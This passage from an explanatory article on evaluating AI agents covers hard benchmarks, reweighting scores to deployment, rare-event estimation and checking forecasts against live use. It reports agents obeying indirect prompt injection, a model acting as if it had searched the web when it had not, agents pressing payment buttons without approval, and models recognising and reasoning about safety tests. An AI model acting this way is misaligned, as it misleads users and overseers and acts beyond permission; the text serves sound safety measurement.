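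Hard items also let developers study weaknesses that are still too rare in ordinary samples. Jandial and colleagues' program could give a developer dozens of confusing layouts for training in an afternoon. Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions to find valid examples that each system fails, alongside regular tests on ordinary material. Comparing how much searching it takes to find each system's failures is much fairer than scoring every system on examples chosen because one system failed them.

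The argument that hard sets stay useful longer has held up less well. ScreenSpot-Pro went from very hard to nearly solved in under two years. A hard set probably lasts longer than an easy one, but builders shouldn't expect it to last many years.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial selection to questions that are easy for people. The benchmark, which Google researchers published in November, has 544 questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colours of certain letters in a neon sign.

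#### How the questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions in 23 categories, such as counting objects and following simple rules. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy for people to explain and solve, and a leading model's failure on it had to seem absurd. They then wrote four variants of each question, for example by renaming things or changing the layout of a picture. At least one of seven models had to fail each variant.

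This produced 315 families of five questions. Four people answered the original question in each family, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. Kelly and colleagues dropped the 64 families where fewer than three of the four answered correctly. An audit then removed another 115 families, 46% of those it checked, for reasons such as ambiguity, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. That share fits the tendency of filters to collect flawed items. The team then dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, leaving four questions per family.

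The model filter was fairly loose. If each of the five models answers a question correctly 98% of the time, there is a one-in-three chance of at least one error in 20 independent tries, so the question could easily get in. This is why the filtering models don't score 0 on the finished benchmark, where GPT-5.5 gets 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets 60.0%.

#### Ceilings and floors

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after they had finished collecting questions. They ran each question six times and used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

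| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first five models score highest when they have to be right every time, averaging 86%. On a single try, they score between 96% and 98%. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when they have to be right every time. Refusals to answer account for 4.4 of those 29.4 points.

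Kelly and colleagues call a model's chance of getting at least one of the 16 tries right its ceiling, and its chance of getting all 16 right its floor. The ceiling is at least 98.5% for every model, while the floor ranges from 18.6% to 92.4%. They conclude that models fail these tasks mainly because they are inconsistent, and rarely because they lack the ability.

This is only partly true of the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra's score only rises from 97.8% to 97.9% if one success in four tries at the same question is enough. It therefore fails about 11 of the 544 questions almost every time, and these account for nearly all of the families it loses. The family ceiling doesn't show this because it gives credit for a family if any of its four questions is answered correctly. Across all 18 models, about half of the gap between a model's floor and 100% comes from questions the model always fails, and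 half from questions it sometimes gets right.

Many of these failures also occur in several models. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants produced 11 wrong answers in total.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. More reasoning hardly helped with this. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its floor from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. People, by contrast, did best on vision tasks.

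A single person also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions in the final benchmark correctly. If those mistakes were independent, that person would get all four questions in a family right about 68% of the time, even with only one try at each. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people for consistency, so the models' floors can't be compared with a human floor.

#### What it means for deployment

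Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are not "a uniform sample of everyday queries", so both the 97% and the 86% probably understate how often a model will get simple things right at work. The make-up of the filtering panel may also have affected the ranking. The panel for the variants had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and OpenAI's models took the top two places. Li's results suggest that any advantage from the panel's make-up would be small, but Kelly and colleagues used a different selection rule, and nobody has measured its effect.

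The consistency requirement doesn't depend on adversarial selection, and may be the more useful of the two for a company. A tester could take 100 routine clicks from the company's own logs, write a few natural variants of each instruction, and run each variant several times. This would measure how reliable the agent is on the company's own work, which a set of hard questions can't do.

### When to reweight a hard set and when to report it separately

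Weighting the results by target size can't correct the benchmark made from M's 100 misses. M scores 0 in every size bin, so any set of weights gives 0. N's accuracy in each bin describes only the targets of that size that M missed. If N hits 50 of the 100, its accuracy on the original 1,000 clicks could be anything from 5% to 95%, because nobody has run N on the other 900.

The builder could have avoided this by keeping a random sample of the clicks that M hit. Suppose the benchmark contains all 100 of M's misses and 100 of its 900 hits, so each sampled hit stands for nine clicks. If N shares half of M's failures, it would hit 50 of M's misses and, on average, 94.4 of M's sampled hits. Its estimated total is 50 + 9 × 94.4, or about 900 of the 1,000 clicks, which gives the correct 90%. This works because every click had a known, nonzero chance of getting into the benchmark. Li notes that reweighting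 the remaining items cannot make up for items that a rule was certain to exclude.

What to do with a hard set therefore depends mostly on how its builders chose the items:

| How the items were chosen | How to use the score |
|---|---|
| By software, target size or another visible property, without using any model's answers | Reweight it to the deployment shares, provided that every important bin has items |
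| By a model's failures, with a random sample of its successes and a record of the sampling rates | Weight each item by one divided by its chance of selection, then adjust to the deployment shares |
| By a model's failures, with no successes kept | Report it separately, and leave the filtering models out of the ranking |
| By an unrecorded search for failures | Use the items to look for weaknesses, and don't treat the percentage as a forecast |

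Builders can make the third kind of set more useful by naming the models on the panel, stating the selection rule and publishing each model's answers. Readers can then at least see whether a low score comes from a model on the panel or a related model.

A hard set that can't be reweighted should also stay out of the overall average, because its weight there would depend on how many hard items someone happened to collect.

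## When deliberately hard items mislead about safety

Safety tests rely on deliberately hard items even more than capability tests do. These items mislead when readers take the failure rate on them for the accident rate in deployment. The weight a hard item deserves depends on what the tester wants to find out.

Estimating how often harm will occur in ordinary use is a forecast, so it needs deployment weights. Frequency doesn't matter when estimating how bad the worst case could be, and a list of the agent's permissions is often better evidence for that than any test. An agent with no access to the company's bank account can't empty it, however badly it behaves. Deployment weights give the wrong answer about what an attacker could achieve by choosing what the agent sees, because an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random from the company's logs.

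### One hostile text in 10,000 sessions

Web pages, emails and documents sometimes contain text meant to make an AI agent follow a stranger's instructions instead of its user's. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Suppose an agent obeys such text in 20% of adversarial test items, and the text appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary sessions (both numbers are invented). In a million sessions, the agent would meet hostile text 100 times and obey it about 20 times. Someone who took the 20% as the failure rate in ordinary use would expect 200,000 incidents.

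A test on ordinary sessions has the opposite problem. Suppose the company runs the agent through 3,000 of them and sees no incidents. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)^3000

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. With the usual 95% confidence, the company can therefore rule out only rates above one in 1,000, or 1,000 incidents in a million sessions. That is 50 times the number it should expect. (A handy shortcut is that zero failures in n tries gives an upper bound of about 3/n.)

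The 3,000 sessions would hardly distinguish this agent from one that obeys every hostile text. They contain 0.3 such texts on average, so even that agent would complete all 3,000 without an incident about 74% of the time. Lowering the bound to 20 incidents per million sessions would take 150,000 sessions without an incident.

Measuring the two numbers separately takes much less work. With 500 adversarial items, the 20% failure rate has a standard error of 1.8 points. The company can estimate how often hostile text occurs by scanning old sessions for it, without running the agent. If the scan finds 100 cases in a million sessions, the forecast is 20 incidents, with a standard error of about 3. This assumes that the scan catches all the hostile text and that the test items resemble it. If the test's builders kept only items that some model had failed, the 20% is probably too high for the hostile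 text that agents ordinarily meet.

#### When attackers adapt

The size of a button doesn't change because an agent keeps missing it, but the amount of hostile text on the web may well change because agents obey it. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, study how common such instructions are on real web pages, and any figure of this kind will need regular updating. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes Google as finding a 32% relative increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026, in repeated scans of a public archive of the web. An increase of that size would raise the forecast from 20 incidents to about 26. (The scans count pages, though, and a company needs to know how often its own agents visit them.)

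Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites. Suppose a template that works well on this agent spreads, so that hostile text appears in one of every 1,000 sessions and the agent obeys it 60% of the time. The company would then have 600 incidents per million sessions, 30 times the forecast, without any change to the agent.

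A forecast from last month's logs assumes that attackers will keep behaving as they did then. A more honest approach would be to publish forecasts for several levels of attack and rescan the logs whenever the agent gains a new permission or many new users.

If someone is targeting the company, the one-in-10,000 figure is irrelevant. An attacker who sends ten hostile messages, each with an independent 20% chance of success, has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 1% per message, 100 messages would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The adversarial test is the right evidence in this case, though it may be too mild, because a determined attacker can keep looking for attacks that work after the test's builders have stopped.

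### Sampling rare events often and counting them fairly

Engineers who test self-driving cars also need to measure rare events, in their case crashes. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to make crashes common in a simulator and still estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

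The researchers first used recordings of real driving to work out how often people brake, accelerate or change lanes in each situation. At every step of the simulation, their program multiplies how often drivers would make each move by how likely that move is to cause a crash. It adds up the results for each nearby vehicle and makes dangerous moves more likely for the vehicle with the highest total. The other vehicles drive normally. The program changed fewer than 2% of the moves around the car under test.

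Each crash then gets a weight,

weight = P ÷ q

where P is the probability of the adjusted moves in normal traffic and q is their probability in the simulator. This is the importance weighting used earlier for click targets, but here the testers choose q themselves. Suppose that drivers cut in front of the car in one of every 1,000 situations of a certain kind, and the simulator makes them do it in half. A crash after one such cut-in counts as 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002 of a crash. If it took two independent cut-ins, it counts as 0.000004. Adding up the weighted crashes and dividing by the number of tests gives an unbiased estimate of the normal rate.

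Without the weights, the crash rate for one of the two simulated cars was nearly 300,000 times too high. The car crashed in 4.6% of its 400-metre tests, but in normal traffic it would drive an average of 1.54 million miles between crashes, which is equivalent to about 1.6 crashes per 10 million tests.

Feng, Sun and colleagues later trained a neural network to choose the dangerous moves (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The raw crash rate in one set of simulations was 0.32%, about 20,000 times the rate in normal traffic, but the weighted rates matched those in normal traffic within the precision of the estimates. They also drove a real car around two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

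| Car and setting | Normal traffic | Adjusted traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulated car (2021) | 43.9 million | 87,400 | About 500 times |
| Second simulated car (2021) | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |
| Simulated car, two-lane highway (2023) | 190 million | 91,000 | About 2,100 times |
| Real car, highway track (2023) | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track (2023) | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

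#### The same method for agents

A company could put hostile text in half of 1,000 test sessions. Each of those 500 sessions then has a weight of 0.0002, which is the rate of hostile text in deployment (0.0001) divided by its rate in the test (0.5). If the agent obeys the text in 100 of them, the weighted total is 0.02 incidents in 1,000 sessions, which is again 20 per million.

The other 500 sessions have a weight of about 2 each. A single incident among them would add 2,000 per million to the estimate. Even with no incidents, the rate from causes other than hostile text could be as high as 6,000 per million. The estimate of 20 per million is therefore fairly precise for one known cause of harm, but the company has learned very little about other causes.

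As with filtered benchmarks, weighting can't correct for a harmful situation that had no chance of appearing in the test. In 2021, Feng and colleagues avoided such gaps in their simulated traffic by having the chosen vehicle behave normally part of the time. But the 2023 experiments varied only the traffic and the roads, so they can't show how often the car would crash in fog. Likewise, an agent test that puts hostile text only on web pages can't show how the agent would respond to hostile text in an email.

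A test also needs to give dangerous situations more than a tiny chance of appearing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the weights can otherwise become so large that the estimate swings wildly or collapses, even though the test produces plenty of failures. A tester should check the largest weights as well as the number of failures.

Failures can also be rare because the same input leads to harm only once in many attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that sampling one answer per prompt may create false confidence, since repeated sampling eventually produces a harmful answer to many more prompts. Its method generates answers with a less safe model, then weights them by how likely the original model was to produce them. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier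 and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort to partly written answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. Neither method was designed for sessions of many clicks, but a tester could similarly run an agent repeatedly from saved points in a session.

### Forecasting failures that the test didn't produce

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave over many more requests than anyone can test. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from these probabilities. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a probability of one in 10,000.

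Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a 10^−4 probability of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 10^−3 probability. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. Jones and colleagues assume it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the next two exponents are −2.25 and −1.69. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about 0.6% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

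In one study, researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the queries. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

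A forecast that is accurate only to within a factor of ten can be good enough to decide whether to release a model. If a company can tolerate 100 incidents and the forecast is 0.5, an error of that size wouldn't change the decision. If the forecast is 50, the company needs more data.

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and note that real attackers may adapt. For most of the misuse forecasts, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which can be calculated without sampling. An agent's harmful action may come after dozens of steps, so measuring its probability directly means running whole sessions many times. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times would take 100,000 sessions.

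### Tests made from real conversations

Jones and colleagues had a model write their queries, but a developer with an earlier model in use can take them from its conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random conversations with a previous model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations to compare the predicted and observed rates.

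One study compared simulated conversations with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts chosen because they had previously led to misbehaviour. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. The challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, which is about chance. This is direct evidence that a set of prompts selected for failures can be a poor guide to whether ordinary use is getting safer.

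The predictions of actual rates were also fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to predicting either 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true rate is 10. But overall, the simulation was only about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially. Developers should therefore compare a forecast like this with the previous rate before paying for the simulation.

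Williams and colleagues' worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later observed 35.2, an error of a factor of 21. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, much of their largest errors remained, so changes in what users asked weren't the main cause. The simulator didn't reproduce the real software closely enough. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

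Realism is harder to achieve for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on real files and websites could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave that model access to the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge trying to pick out the real session then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without these resources, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

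None of this helps much with very rare events. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The agent in the earlier example has an incident in one of every 50,000 sessions. If each session contains ten messages, that is one incident in 500,000 messages, which is too rare for this method to measure, even though a million sessions would produce 20 incidents.

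Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for that choice, as in the driving tests. OpenAI describes a tool called LASER, which uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to find the most useful data for safety evaluations. Estimating a rate from the data LASER selects would also require a record of each conversation's chance of being selected.

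### Weighting clicks by the harm of a miss

So far every incident has counted the same. For clicks this is plainly wrong, since missing a search box wastes a few seconds and hitting "Delete" can destroy a year's records. Expected harm is

frequency × chance of the mistake × cost of the mistake

added up over all the kinds of mistake. The cost depends on where the click lands as well as on what the agent was aiming at.

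Suppose an office's agent makes 100,000 clicks a month. On 99,900 of them it misses 3% of the time, and each miss costs 10 cents in lost time. The other 100 are on a small "Archive" icon beside "Delete permanently". The agent misses this icon 20% of the time, and a quarter of those misses hit "Delete permanently", at an average cost of $500. The ordinary misses cost about $300 a month in total and the five accidental deletions cost $2,500, so almost 90% of the harm comes from the 0.1% of clicks aimed at the icon.

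A new agent misses only 1.5% of the ordinary targets but 30% of the "Archive" icons, with the same share landing on "Delete permanently". It misses less often overall, so accuracy rises from 97.0% to 98.5%, but the expected cost also rises, from about $2,800 to $3,900. The office would therefore lose money by choosing the more accurate agent.

To estimate this cost as precisely as possible from a fixed number of test clicks, the office should put about 86% of them on the "Archive" icon, because the best share for each kind of click is proportional to its frequency times the standard deviation of its cost. The resulting test is full of tiny, dangerous targets that people hardly ever click, but it is right for this purpose as long as the office later weights the results by how often each kind of click occurs.

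The $500 is a guess, so the office should recalculate with $50 and $5,000. It should also report the harm-weighted result and the ordinary accuracy separately. Some harms, such as sending medical records to the wrong person, are better handled with a firm limit than with a dollar value. Changing the software may be cheaper than any test, because a confirmation box or a 30-day recycle bin would remove most of the cost.

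#### Stopping before the final click

An agent can do harm even when it clicks the button it meant to click. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) introduces NeXUI, a benchmark of 225 web tasks for agents that help blind and visually impaired people. In 43 tasks, the agent has to stop before an important final action and ask the user. In one, it fills in a payment to a contact but must not press the final payment button. Pausing there counts as success, and acting without approval is a critical violation that fails the whole run.

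This is worth testing, and most grounding benchmarks would score the same click on "Pay" as correct. However, the published results don't show how well agents pause when they should. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, passed 44% of 25 validation tasks, but the tasks that require a pause have no separate score. The models also worked from text descriptions of the pages rather than screenshots.

A separate safety score could make a weak agent look safe, because an agent that gets lost on the first page never reaches the "Pay" button. Suppose an agent attempts all 43 tasks, reaches the final button in ten, and presses it without asking in four. Its violation rate is 9% across all attempts but 40% across those in which it reached the button. The 9% will rise as the agent gets better at filling in forms, even if it is no more likely to press the button without asking once it gets there. A buyer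 should ask for the 40% figure and multiply it by how often the agent will reach such a button in deployment to estimate how often it will commit a violation there.

### Ordinary nuisances

Pop-ups, slow pages and incoming calls are much more common than hostile instructions. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with and without 42 kinds of everyday interference. They listed the unsafe actions and consequences for each task beforehand, and GPT-5.5 judged the recordings. It agreed with human judges about safety 97% of the time on a sample.

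Every agent completed fewer tasks and behaved less safely with the interference. Claude Computer Use, running on Opus 4.8, avoided unsafe behaviour in 98.6% of its runs on clean pages and 78.6% on noisy ones. Two agents that look equally safe on clean screens can differ a lot on noisy ones. AppAgent, a phone agent, fell from 100% to 54.3%, while Mobile-Agent-E fell from 100% to 80.0%.

These percentages also have to be weighted by how often interference occurs in deployment, because every noisy run contained it. Suppose that 5% of an office's sessions have such interference. Claude Computer Use would then behave unsafely in about 2.4% of all sessions, compared with 1.4% if every page were clean. The extra percentage point is 10,000 sessions in a million, or 500 times the 20 incidents from hostile text in the earlier example. Most of these extra unsafe sessions would presumably do less damage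 than an attack, but an office that tested only for attacks would miss them all.

Some of the interference diverted agents even when they finished the task. Wu and colleagues measured this by counting the changes needed to turn a noisy run into the clean one. When the agent succeeded in both runs, very small close buttons on pop-ups caused the biggest diversions, requiring changes that averaged 1.6 times the length of the clean run. Close buttons are easy to leave out of a grounding benchmark because users never ask for a pop-up to be closed. But an agent that misses the button may click on an advertisement instead of returning to its work.

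### False reassurance from hard tests

Treating a hard test's failure rate as the failure rate in deployment usually makes an agent look more dangerous than it is. Hard tests can also make an agent look safer than it is, and weighting the results to match deployment won't correct that error, because the agent behaves differently in the test than in deployment.

One reason is that models can recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 recordings of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of recordings from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

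A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. In the same study's tests for scheming, the model in 26.8% of cases explicitly mentioned in its reasoning, while it worked, that someone was evaluating its alignment, compared with 0.018% in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such tests.

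If the agent in the earlier example obeys hostile text in 20% of test items but in 40% of similar cases that it takes for real work, the forecast should be 40 incidents instead of 20. This problem is probably worst for items that were made odd to make them hard. A tester can reduce it by starting from copies of the company's own pages and adding only the thing under test. Running some harmless tasks in both the old and the new format would show whether the format changes how the agent behaves.

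Hard items can also mislead because an agent can fail a dangerous task through incompetence. Suppose a test hides the button that would complete the harmful action in a crowded toolbar. The agent tries to follow the hostile instruction in 40 of 100 items but hits the button in only ten, so the measured attack success rate is 10%. On a website with a large, clearly labelled button, the same agent might complete nearly all of the 40. A grounding model that located buttons more accurately would also raise the rate, without making the agent any more willing to follow hostile instructions.

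An agent that people try to misuse may fail at long, intricate harmful tasks but still be very good at short ones, such as sending the same deceptive message to thousands of people. A test made only of intricate tasks would give that agent a low danger score. Testers should include easy harmful tasks too. They should also record separately whether the agent refused, tried and failed, or succeeded, because only refusals are evidence that it will still be safe once it gets better at using computers.

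## Checking the prediction against deployed performance

A reweighted score is a prediction that needs to be checked against live results, because agents can behave differently in deployment than in a test, and a company's table of clicks can be wrong. The main check is whether the reweighted score comes closer to those results than the plain score does. If it doesn't, logging the clicks hasn't improved the prediction.

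### Designing the test

The company should finalize the bins and shares before it sees any live results, then record a plain score and a reweighted score for each of several agents. In the worked example, Model A had a plain score of 74.6% and a reweighted score of 90.2%, and Model B had 77.8% and 86.8%.

If the benchmark is full of tiny targets, nearly every agent will do better in deployment, so the plain score is too easy a baseline to beat. A fairer baseline adds the average amount by which earlier agents did better in deployment than on the benchmark. If that amount were 12 points, the baseline would forecast 86.6% for A and 89.8% for B. Both figures are plausible, but B is still ahead. If A does better in deployment, only the reweighted scores will have predicted it.

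The company's software should assign each incoming session to an agent at random. If staff choose the agent, they may give the hardest jobs to the one they trust most, which would make that agent look worse. People then judge a random sample of outcomes without knowing which agent produced them. Ratings that users volunteer are not a good substitute. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied more than 36,000 live sessions with OpenHands, an agent for programmers. Users rated only about 5% of the sessions, and they sent more messages in those sessions than in the others.

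The judges have to judge the same kind of outcome that the score forecasts, whether that is a single click or a whole task. For a click score, they mark the intended target of each sampled click and record whether the agent hit it on the first attempt. Counting retries would distort the result, even if the forecast was exactly right. If A kept clicking until it hit each target, targets under 16 pixels would make up 7.4% of its clicks instead of 5%, and 89.1% of its clicks would land instead of 90.2%.

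AI judges are cheaper than people, but their mistakes can shift the measured success rate by more than the prediction error the company is looking for. *MobileGym* (2026), which presents a simulator for phone agents, reports a manual review of 118 runs on a real phone. Two AI judges were each wrong about 12 of the runs, though not all the same ones. If a judge is wrong about 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will appear to succeed 82% of the time.

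A company can correct for an AI judge's errors by having people judge a random sample of the same sessions. Suppose people find that 88% of 300 sessions succeeded, while the AI judge passes 80% of those sessions and 82% of another 5,000. The AI judge's pass rate is 2 points higher for the other sessions, so their estimated success rate is 88% plus 2 points, or 90%. Chen and colleagues used a more refined version of this method, in which a statistical model predicted the ratings that users hadn't given. It narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40% on average, as much as collecting 2.7 times as many ratings would have.

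Once it has the results, the company calculates the average gap between forecast and live success across all the agents for each kind of forecast. It also counts how many pairs of agents each kind ranks correctly. Random guessing would rank three agents correctly one time in six, and five agents one time in 120. However, every forecast for one office uses the same share table, so a mistake in the table affects all of them. Testing three agents in each of three offices would therefore be a better test of the method than testing nine agents in one.

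### How many outcomes to judge

Suppose the forecast is 90% and the company wants to notice if it is wrong by 3 points. The approximate number of independent outcomes it needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the success rate and d is the error to detect. The 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing an error of that size. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.03, n is 784. A sample of 384 would have a margin of error of 3 points, which sounds sufficient, but it would miss a real 3-point error about half the time.

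Outcomes from the same person tend to be alike, so each adds less information than an independent outcome would. If each person supplies 20 outcomes and the correlation between them is 0.05, the company needs about 1,530 outcomes from 77 people.

The forecast also has sampling error. The company can ignore this if it only wants to know whether the 90% it announced was off by 3 points. But if it wants to know whether the method is flawed, it has to allow for chance variation in the benchmark items and click logs. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point error requires a combined standard error of at most 1.07 points. Model A's forecast alone had a standard error of 1.3 points, so no number of live outcomes would be enough. The company would first have to add benchmark items and log more people. If that reduced the forecast's standard error to 0.7 points, about 1,370 independent live outcomes would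 be enough.

Telling which of two forecasts is closer can take far less work. A's plain and reweighted scores are nearly 16 points apart, so if its live success rate is 90%, 100 outcomes would be enough to identify the closer one more than 99% of the time. Choosing between the reweighted 90.2% and the adjusted 86.6% with 95% reliability would take about 950 outcomes. Of these tests, confirming which of two agents succeeds more often needs the most outcomes. With live success rates of 90% and 87%, it would take about 1,770 for each agent, or fewer if both can work on copies of the same tasks.

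### What comparisons with the field have found

Nobody appears to have published a test of size-based reweighting on live agents. One reason may be that companies that deploy agents rarely have a benchmark score to compare with their results. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 75% of the teams in its case studies used no benchmark set and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. The closest evidence comes from studies that changed the software, the tasks or the standard of success.

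*MobileGym* comes closest to changing only the software. It ran the same 59 tasks in simulated apps and on a real phone, using one small model before and after training. The model completed 33.9% of the tasks in simulation and 32.2% on the phone before training, and 76.7% and 72.9% after. This is encouraging, but with one attempt at each of 59 tasks, the 72.9% has a margin of error of about 11 points. *MobileGym* also chose the tasks by how the two versions of the model had done in simulation, and left out eight that involved irreversible actions or account states it couldn't reproduce, which are probably the kinds of tasks where real phones differ most from simulators.

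*AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 agents on simulated copies of 17 phone apps but didn't compare their success with success in the real apps. In a test of how realistic the copies looked, seven people compared matching screenshots of the real and simulated apps. They couldn't decide which was real in 46.3% of 510 judgements and were right in 81% of the rest, so the copies look realistic, but people can often tell them from the real apps.

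Feng and colleagues also checked whether leaving out pages that the tasks don't need makes the simulator too easy. An agent that opens a missing page sees a notice that the page is under development, whereas a real app might take it further off course. In 28 of 654 audited runs (4.3%), an agent saw such a notice and still succeeded, so the missing pages can have added at most about 4 percentage points to the success rate in those runs. They say that studies in real apps are still needed.

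Agreement looks much worse when the tasks change as well. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 11 models on both AndroidWorld, which uses emulated phones, and Xiaomi's own test of 100 tasks in live apps on real phones. UI-Venus-1.5-30B scored 77.6% on AndroidWorld and 21% on the real phones, while Seed 1.8 scored 70.7% and 65%. The rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.29, or about 0.05 without Xiaomi's own model. Nine of the models are within 10 points of each other on AndroidWorld, so some of the reordering is luck. Xiaomi's tasks also differ from AndroidWorld's, and 57% involve more than one app. The *MobileGym* result suggests that the change of tasks matters more than the change from emulated to real phones, though that experiment was small.

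METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) changed only the standard of success. Four maintainers, the people who decide which code a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for three projects without knowing who or what had written them. Nearly all had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the models' success rate was still 24.2 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

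METR points out that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now. But this kind of gap would remain even if the benchmark were reweighted to have exactly the right mix of tasks.

Chen and colleagues compared benchmark scores with ratings from live users. They assigned models to conversations at random and sorted the rated sessions into seven kinds of programming work, each with a matching benchmark. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, the differences in user ratings correlated with the differences in benchmark scores at 0.66. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the correlation was slightly negative. GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven kinds of work. With only seven points in each comparison,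 neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The overall preference for Claude, however, was statistically significant.

*Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on 12 computer-use agents and found "striking ranking reversals relative to static benchmarks". People preferred agents mainly for their correct results, which makes the reversals harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. Votes can be used to check a predicted ranking, but not a predicted success rate such as 90%.

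These studies give good reason to distrust an uncorrected benchmark score. It is unknown whether weighting by target size would have improved any of the forecasts.

### Reading a failed forecast

If the live result differs from the forecast by more than chance can explain, the company should go back to the bins. Suppose Model A's live hit rate is 86.5% instead of 90.2%, and the judged clicks look like this (all the numbers are invented):

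| Short side | Forecast share | Live share | Accuracy in the test | Live accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 px | 5% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 16 to under 24 px | 35% | 35% | 85% | 85% |
| 24 to 48 px | 40% | 37% | 95% | 90% |
| Over 48 px | 20% | 18% | 97% | 97% |

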